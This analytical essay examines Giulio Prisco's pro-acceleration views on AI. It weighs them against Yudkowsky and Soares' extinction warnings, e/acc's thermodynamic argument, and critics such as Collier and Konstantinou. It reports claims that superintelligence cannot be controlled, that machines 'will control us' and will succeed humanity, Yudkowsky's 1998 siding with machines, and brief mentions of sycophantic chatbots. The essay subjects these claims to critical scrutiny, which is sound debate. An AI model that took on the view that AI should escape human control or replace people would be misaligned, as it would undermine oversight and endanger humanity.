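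A model of somebody's inner speech could predict what that person would say without being that person. The problem is clearest if the original is still alive. Stefano Vaj pointed out at the July 2025 colloquium that copying a mind without destroying the original could produce two selves, which would then diverge. If the copy is a second person while the original lives, it is hard to see how the original's death would make the copy the original person. Gradual replacement by implants avoids this difficulty better and is closer to what Prisco means by merger. But it takes time, and the machines would have to wait for humans to complete it.

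In *A conversation with Gregory Stock (2)*, a podcast from March 2026, Stock foresaw a cyborg future and thought that nothing would replace lived experience, but Prisco said that "the organic component will eventually disappear". Prisco had also "made peace" with the idea that in a few centuries the word "humanity" might mean the same as "artificial intelligence". This guess is about who will count as human, while Prisco's 2023 guess of a few million years was about the last biological humans. Prisco compared the change to growing up and said it should not be scary.

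Prisco welcomes a gradual succession that people would live through, not a massacre. In a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Prisco wrote in Mindplex that the sudden extinction of "people like me" should not happen. Prisco and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a superintelligence would bring a gradual succession or a massacre.

### What would an uncontrolled AI want?

In the 2024 interview, Prisco called the idea of controlling AI in the long term "ridiculous". Prisco argued that parents cannot control children who are only a little smarter or quicker than they are, and that a superintelligence would be millions of times smarter than people. "If anything," Prisco said, "they will control us." In the 2025 review, Prisco agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the alignment problem is a real obstacle. They hold that nobody yet knows how to solve it, but Prisco went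 further and declared that it "can't be solved".

The comparison with children supports the claim about control quite well. But parents usually survive losing control of their children because children are born with human feelings and grow up among people who love them, and an AI starts with neither advantage. Prisco also treats alignment as imposing values on a mind that is already smarter than its makers, whereas alignment researchers hope to shape the values earlier, while the system is still being trained and is weak enough to correct.

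Prisco argues only briefly that a superintelligence would be benevolent. In his 2025 review, he accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of imagining a machine with a single obsession, like the hypothetical AI that turns the universe into paperclips. He finds this implausible and writes that a superintelligence "will not be a thing, but a person." He reasons that humans have a fairly narrow range of values and still find room for compassion towards other sentient beings, so a superintelligence, with its wider range, should have room for it too.

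A machine with room for compassion will not necessarily be compassionate. Humans feel for other animals and still kill billions of them a year for food. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also does not require a machine with only one aim, since a machine with a thousand strange aims would still have uses for the matter that people are made of. The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the speakers Prisco invited in July 2025, unintentionally illustrated how compassionate machines could still destroy the planet. He predicted that machine intelligence would eventually have to consume the Earth, including its people, and would then be morally obliged to resurrect everyone as simulations. This is Tipler's view, not Prisco's.

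Other critics of the book offer Prisco stronger arguments. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, points out that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. They go wrong in recognisable ways. For example, a chatbot flatters its users because flattery keeps them coming back, and an early Microsoft chatbot behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, adds that an AI might seek some power without seeking all of it, just as a person who wants to cross a street isn't driven to conquer the city.

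These reasons are stronger than Prisco's, and they fit the idea of mind children, since children resemble their parents. But they do not show that AI will be kind. Human writing contains much cruelty, and Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that techniques which worked on a small model in 2023 may fail on much more capable ones.

Prisco admits that a superintelligence might destroy the Earth, but says they will still go out tomorrow even though a random shooter might kill them. This comparison ignores the odds, since going out carries a tiny risk, while Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%. Prisco gives no figure of their own. Prisco answers the objection that a shooter does not kill everyone by saying that one malicious person with an engineered plague could, and that a superintelligence might catch that person in time. This answer assumes that the superintelligence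 would already be on our side.

### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

The young Yudkowsky went further than Prisco ever has. In 1998, as Konstantinou recounts, Yudkowsky declared that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether a Singularity would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms, but said that if it came down to "Us or Them, I'm with Them." Prisco expects that no one will have to choose, because the machines and the humans will be the same people.

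Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon became more worried about the risks and turned the organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, towards preventing them. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. He gave up that assumption when he concluded that an extremely intelligent mind could still have no interest in people. Prisco expects wider intelligence to bring wider compassion, which is close to the belief Yudkowsky abandoned. The 2025 review mentions the "U-turn" and allows that Yudkowsky may simply have thought hard and changed his mind, but it does not discuss this reason for the change.

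### Who builds it, and how fast

Prisco believes nobody can control a superintelligence, which weakens the warning about the "bad guys" because it makes it less important who builds the first one. Prisco could answer that parents influence their children without controlling them. *Bats and bits* notes that people shape AIs, sometimes unconsciously, when they choose the algorithms and the training data. The first builder would then matter because the machine would start out with some of its makers' character.

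This is a good answer, but Prisco cannot accept it and also hold that alignment is hopeless. If makers can influence what an AI values, it is worth taking time to learn how to do this well, which was part of what the pause letter asked for.

The comparison with children raises the same problem about speed, since good parents do not rush their children's development. Alan Turing proposed building "child machines" that would learn from experience and guidance. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) contrasts these machines, which people would raise like human children, with today's pretrained models. *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a Manila Bulletin column, blames the hallucinations and bluffing of current chatbots on developers who try to build finished adults.

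Prisco could reply that children learn by living in the world, and that nobody raises a child by forbidding it to grow. Similarly, AIs that millions of people use will make mistakes that their developers can see and correct. This argument works against an indefinite ban, but less well against the 2023 letter, which would have left GPT-4 in use.

By July 2026 Prisco was willing to consider slowing down a little. In a review of *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026), by the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci, Prisco recalls telling Geraci that he was pressing the accelerator and the brake at once. Geraci replied that there were two cars, and that the one that should slow down was driven by "bad guys" who wanted money and power. The bad guys here were technology billionaires such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, whereas Prisco's earlier warnings had been about armies and terrorists. Prisco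 agreed that the bad guys were driving too fast and too recklessly, but insisted that there was only one car and that "they are the ones who can drive!"

Prisco thinks nicer people should repair what these drivers break, and might persuade them to go "a bit slower and more carefully" until the next milestones, one of which is "real AI". If that includes superintelligence, Yudkowsky would answer that the repairs must be made before anyone builds it.

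## How far does Prisco go along with effective accelerationism?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the movement closest to Prisco's position on AI. He agrees with its main demand, that people should develop AI at full speed, and with most of the cosmic reasoning behind it. In 2024 he expressed one vague reservation, that the movement was too indifferent to people.

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, as The New Atlantis reports in *Tech Strikes Back*. He and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In late 2023 Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a quantum-computing researcher and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware company. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many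 people who worry about AI.

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord want markets, not governments, to work out what a new technology is good for. They compare society to a population under natural selection, which needs variety to adapt. They argue that regulators suppress that variety and rely on models too simple for such a complicated system. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero or nearly zero, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile essay on the movement.

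### Extropianism revived

Prisco's newsletter "Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good" came out days after Verdon lost his anonymity in December 2023. Prisco had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. One reader suggested that the label suits utilitarians rather than people who prefer virtue ethics. Prisco wrote that he might adopt it, though his favourite state of mind was calm contemplation of the future, or "slow/acc".

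Effective accelerationism gave Prisco the same "vibes" as 1990s extropianism, and by 2024 he was calling it extropianism adapted to the present decade. Truthdig makes the same connection much less sympathetically. It quotes Prisco's newsletter in support and points out that the name of Verdon's company comes from the extropians.

Prisco goes back further, to the Italian futurists, who celebrated speed and machines in the early twentieth century. In the 2024 interview he notes that the investor Marc Andreessen quotes futurism's founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, probably the best-known statement of e/acc. Marinetti's own manifesto also glorified war, which fits poorly with e/acc's stated aim of human flourishing.

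Prisco also shares e/acc's contempt for regulators. In futurist David Orban's *Technological Optimism and e/acc*, a conversation that Prisco later drew on for the 2024 article, he said that regulators "will not succeed". He expected economic interest, consumer demand and the belief that progress follows the will of the universe to push technology past them. If that is right, regulation can't do much harm, and there is little need to campaign against it. Prisco's "bad guys" argument needs regulators who are strong enough to stop careful developers but too weak to stop the others, which is possible but isn't what he described to Orban.

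### The thermodynamic argument

The founders of e/acc claim that physics is on their side. Prisco explained their argument in 2024 roughly as follows:

1. A closed system drifts towards maximum disorder, or entropy. A gas that starts in one corner of a box spreads until it fills the box, and then nothing important happens.
2. A living thing is not closed. It takes in usable energy, does something with it and gives off waste, so it stays ordered while its surroundings become more disordered.
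3. Pockets of local order therefore speed up the growth of disorder in the universe as a whole, and very ordered pockets speed it up most.
4. To follow the "thermodynamic will of the universe", people should build extremely ordered systems and make them grow through space.

Prisco's favourite illustration is a room that would slowly become untidy if left alone. To speed this up, the universe "creates a messy teenager and puts him in the room". Beff Jezos and Bayeslord extend the idea to intelligence, which helps living things find energy, and then to companies and markets, calling capitalism a form of intelligence. More powerful AI would continue the same process.

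The account of gases and living things is textbook physics. But order alone doesn't speed up the growth of disorder. A diamond is far more ordered than a human body, yet it doesn't make its surroundings more disordered. E/acc relies on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation" for its claim that nature favours systems that use a lot of energy.

### What England's physics shows

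England's theory concerns matter that an outside force keeps supplying with energy, while the surroundings stay at a steady temperature and absorb the waste heat. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared two states, A and B, that such matter might reach from the same starting point. With some simplifying assumptions, they found

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + ln(R_A / R_B) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

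Here P is the probability of reaching a state, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Other things being equal, A is the likelier outcome if

- more arrangements of the particles count as A (Ω);
- the system could more easily return from A to the start (R), since a low barrier helps movement in both directions;
- the system gives off more heat, on average, on the way to A (Ψ);
- the amount of heat varies less from one path to another (Φ).

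They illustrate the role of heat with a particle in the middle of three hollows, which is at first equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then makes the left hollow and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together. The particle usually hops left when the barrier is low. The hollow is low then too, so the particle drops into it and gives off heat. Hopping back is as hard as before, so the particle drifts left, giving off heat as it goes.

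Matter can adapt to its energy supply in this way without being alive. This finding is much weaker than the claim that the universe wants more intelligence, because heat is only one of several competing influences. Perunov and colleagues say that the path with the most heat isn't necessarily a likely one. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which the matter ended up worse at absorbing energy than it had been earlier.

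*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines how e/acc uses the theory. Its author accepts England's derivation but points out that it requires an outside source of energy. The Sun provides this for the Earth, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the theory can't be used to infer what the universe favours.

The theory doesn't single out life on Earth either. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Lifeless Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does. If producing entropy were the goal, people would do best to throw everything into black holes, which hold vastly more entropy than all the stars. The essay calculates that a colony of bacteria could never produce as much entropy by eating its food as somebody could by dropping the food into a black hole. A comment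 on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's 2015 warning that the idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

Prisco finds a political hint in England's 2020 book, which likens a view of how cells behave to "an economist's understanding of the free market". But England uses the market to explain cells, and that isn't an argument for leaving AI to the market.

England has also objected to people drawing grand conclusions from his work. Prisco mentions that the theory became popular through a Dan Brown novel, in which a character thinks it might make religion obsolete. England, an observant Jew, replied in the Wall Street Journal that physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life" (article preserved in the 2017 mailing-list thread *Proofs of God*). In *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life* (Jewish Review of Books), he called the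 laws of physics "human contrivances", meaning models that people make of whatever is predictable in the world, and such models have no will for anybody to follow.

Prisco had his own doubts about the physics. In the 2023 newsletter he wrote that understanding how life and consciousness emerge would probably take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He still endorsed the "will of the universe", and his confidence in it seems to come from cosmism, which he held long before e/acc existed. If so, refuting the thermodynamics would probably not change his mind, but the thermodynamics also gives his cosmism no independent support.

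### Can a physical tendency tell anyone what to do?

Even if nature did favour ever greater and more intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help bring them about. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger living things, which nobody would accept as a medical opinion.

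The LessWrong essay adds that someone falling from an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If acceleration were a law like gravity, nobody would need a movement to promote it. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to, and that reason has to come from their values.

A defender of e/acc could answer that values evolve too, and that people will come to value growth because cultures that favour it will outlast the others. That may be right, but it only predicts which values will be common, and common values can be bad.

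### Nick Land and the "human face"

Prisco disagrees with e/acc about Nick Land, the English philosopher whom its founders credit with an earlier version of the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Land's reputation as a founding member of the "Dark Enlightenment", an online right-wing movement sceptical of liberal democracy. Prisco explains Land's philosophy as the view that the self-accelerating machine of technology and capitalism has become the main driver of history.

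Prisco describes it as an engine "of metal and fire, indifferent to people's hopes and sufferings", and says he stops fully agreeing at this point. He reasons that people are part of the universe and their will is part of its will, so the universe cannot be completely indifferent to them.

This reply weakens e/acc more than Prisco seems to intend. Yudkowsky and the people who signed the pause letter are also part of the universe. If everyone's will counts, the "will of the universe" includes the wish to slow down, and nobody can use the phrase to settle whether to build superintelligence.

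Prisco asks for a version of e/acc "with a human face", but only "as far as possible", because he puts our cosmic destiny and duty first. He names no harm that would justify slowing down and no protection that people should keep even if it got in the way. He concedes that e/acc may seem "too cold and metallic", then complains that politically correct bureaucrats and enemies of progress already make this criticism far too often. His remedy is to promote beautiful visions of the future, which would improve the movement's image without changing what it does.

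His belief that the machines will take humans with them to the stars has more substance. Some critics think e/acc aims for the opposite, and Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the movement's goal as the "replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". Prisco certainly doesn't want that, but he only predicts that people will be included and does not make acceleration conditional on it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative". As long as Prisco puts cosmic duty first, his version is open to the same charge.

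In 2023 Prisco mentioned a more definite alternative, the d/acc variant proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. D/acc gives priority to technologies that protect people. Prisco said he would watch for other variants, but the 2024 article does not take up Buterin's.

### Inequality and the mobile phone

When asked in 2024 whether e/acc might increase inequality, Prisco answered that all consumer technologies do so at first, but end up making people more equal once someone realises there is more money in selling to everyone. He gave the mobile phone as an example.

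This is reasonable as a point about access. Phones did become cheap, and many people already use chatbots for free. But the worry about AI is largely about who owns it and who still earns a wage, and owning a phone doesn't give someone a share of the phone company. Phones also seldom take over their owners' jobs. If AI takes over enough jobs, fewer customers may be able to afford what sellers offer, and Prisco's mechanism depends on those customers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises e/acc for this "blind faith in markets".

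The phone example leaves out problems that came up later at an event Prisco hosted and in a book he reviewed. At his colloquium in December 2025, the writer David Brin warned of feudal control over AI, according to the Turing Church podcast notes. The same month, Prisco reviewed a book that predicts AI agents will displace workers and set off debates about a universal basic income.

### Gregory Stock's optimism

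In *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (Mindplex, 2025), Prisco called Gregory Stock's book *Generation AI* a much better guide than the cautious or frightening books that had become fashionable. The book is about the children born since 2022 who will grow up with AI companions and tutors. Stock urges governments to reject precautionary bans and to welcome competition between the United States and China as a spur to innovation.

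Stock thinks extinction unlikely because humans and AI form a single "superorganism", in which people build and maintain the machines. This is a better argument than most of Prisco's, since an AI that destroyed the people who kept it running would destroy itself. But the argument holds only while machines depend on people, and Stock also expects robots to take over human labour. Prisco, following Lovelock, expects that dependence to end eventually, so by his own account this protection is temporary.

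In the review, Prisco shows a concern for people that is hard to find in Land. He takes seriously Stock's warning that children might become dependent on AI companions, and hopes the companions will not overprotect them. His main complaint, though, is that the future Stock imagines is too small. Stock expects intelligence to stay mostly within the solar system, partly because a starship would have to be the size of a small city. Prisco answers that a crew of AIs and uploaded humans might fit into something like a Coke can, which lasers could push to nearly the speed of light.

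Stock defended his view when Prisco first raised the disagreement on a mailing list. Prisco posted the finished review to two extropian lists on 11 December 2025. Nine days later, the Google Groups thread, *My review of Gregory Stock's new book*, contained only Prisco's own messages.

### Prisco and the extropians in 2026

By May 2026 Prisco and Max More had swapped views on the pace of progress. In the podcast notes for 2 May, Prisco recalls that he used to find the extropians' timelines unrealistically optimistic, but the AI boom had since made him far more hopeful about all their technologies. Max More had grown more cautious. He doubted that today's language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and he expected regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology.

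The two agreed that AI was already helping with mathematical proofs. Research on ageing is harder to speed up, because researchers have to test treatments on living bodies over years.

More's caution weakens his own case against delay. In January he had argued that slowing AI would lead to the deaths of people who are dying of ageing and might otherwise be saved. If language models are not about to cure ageing, a pause in training larger ones would lead to fewer of those deaths. Prisco's optimism has a drawback too, because faster progress would bring the benefits sooner but leave less time to find out whether a superintelligence can be made safe.

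Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist who hosted the January debate with Yudkowsky, spoke to Prisco for the 17 May episode. She criticised Yudkowsky for relying on frightening metaphors and absolute negativity, and said that people should learn to adapt to AI and evolve alongside it. Her complaint about his style is fair, since a comparison with a chess program does not show what an AI would want, but it does not answer his claims about training. Accelerationists also use metaphors, and describing the universe as having a will is bolder than comparing an AI to a chess program.

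Vita-More's transhumanism is more human-centred than Prisco's. She wants to keep and upgrade the human body, whereas he expects the organic part of humanity to disappear. They agreed that their politics had moved towards a "classic liberal" outlook, which sounds gentler than the "fuck-you libertarianism" Prisco had wanted from the technology world in 2023. He had also told More that he was moving from the label "transhumanist" to "Extropian".
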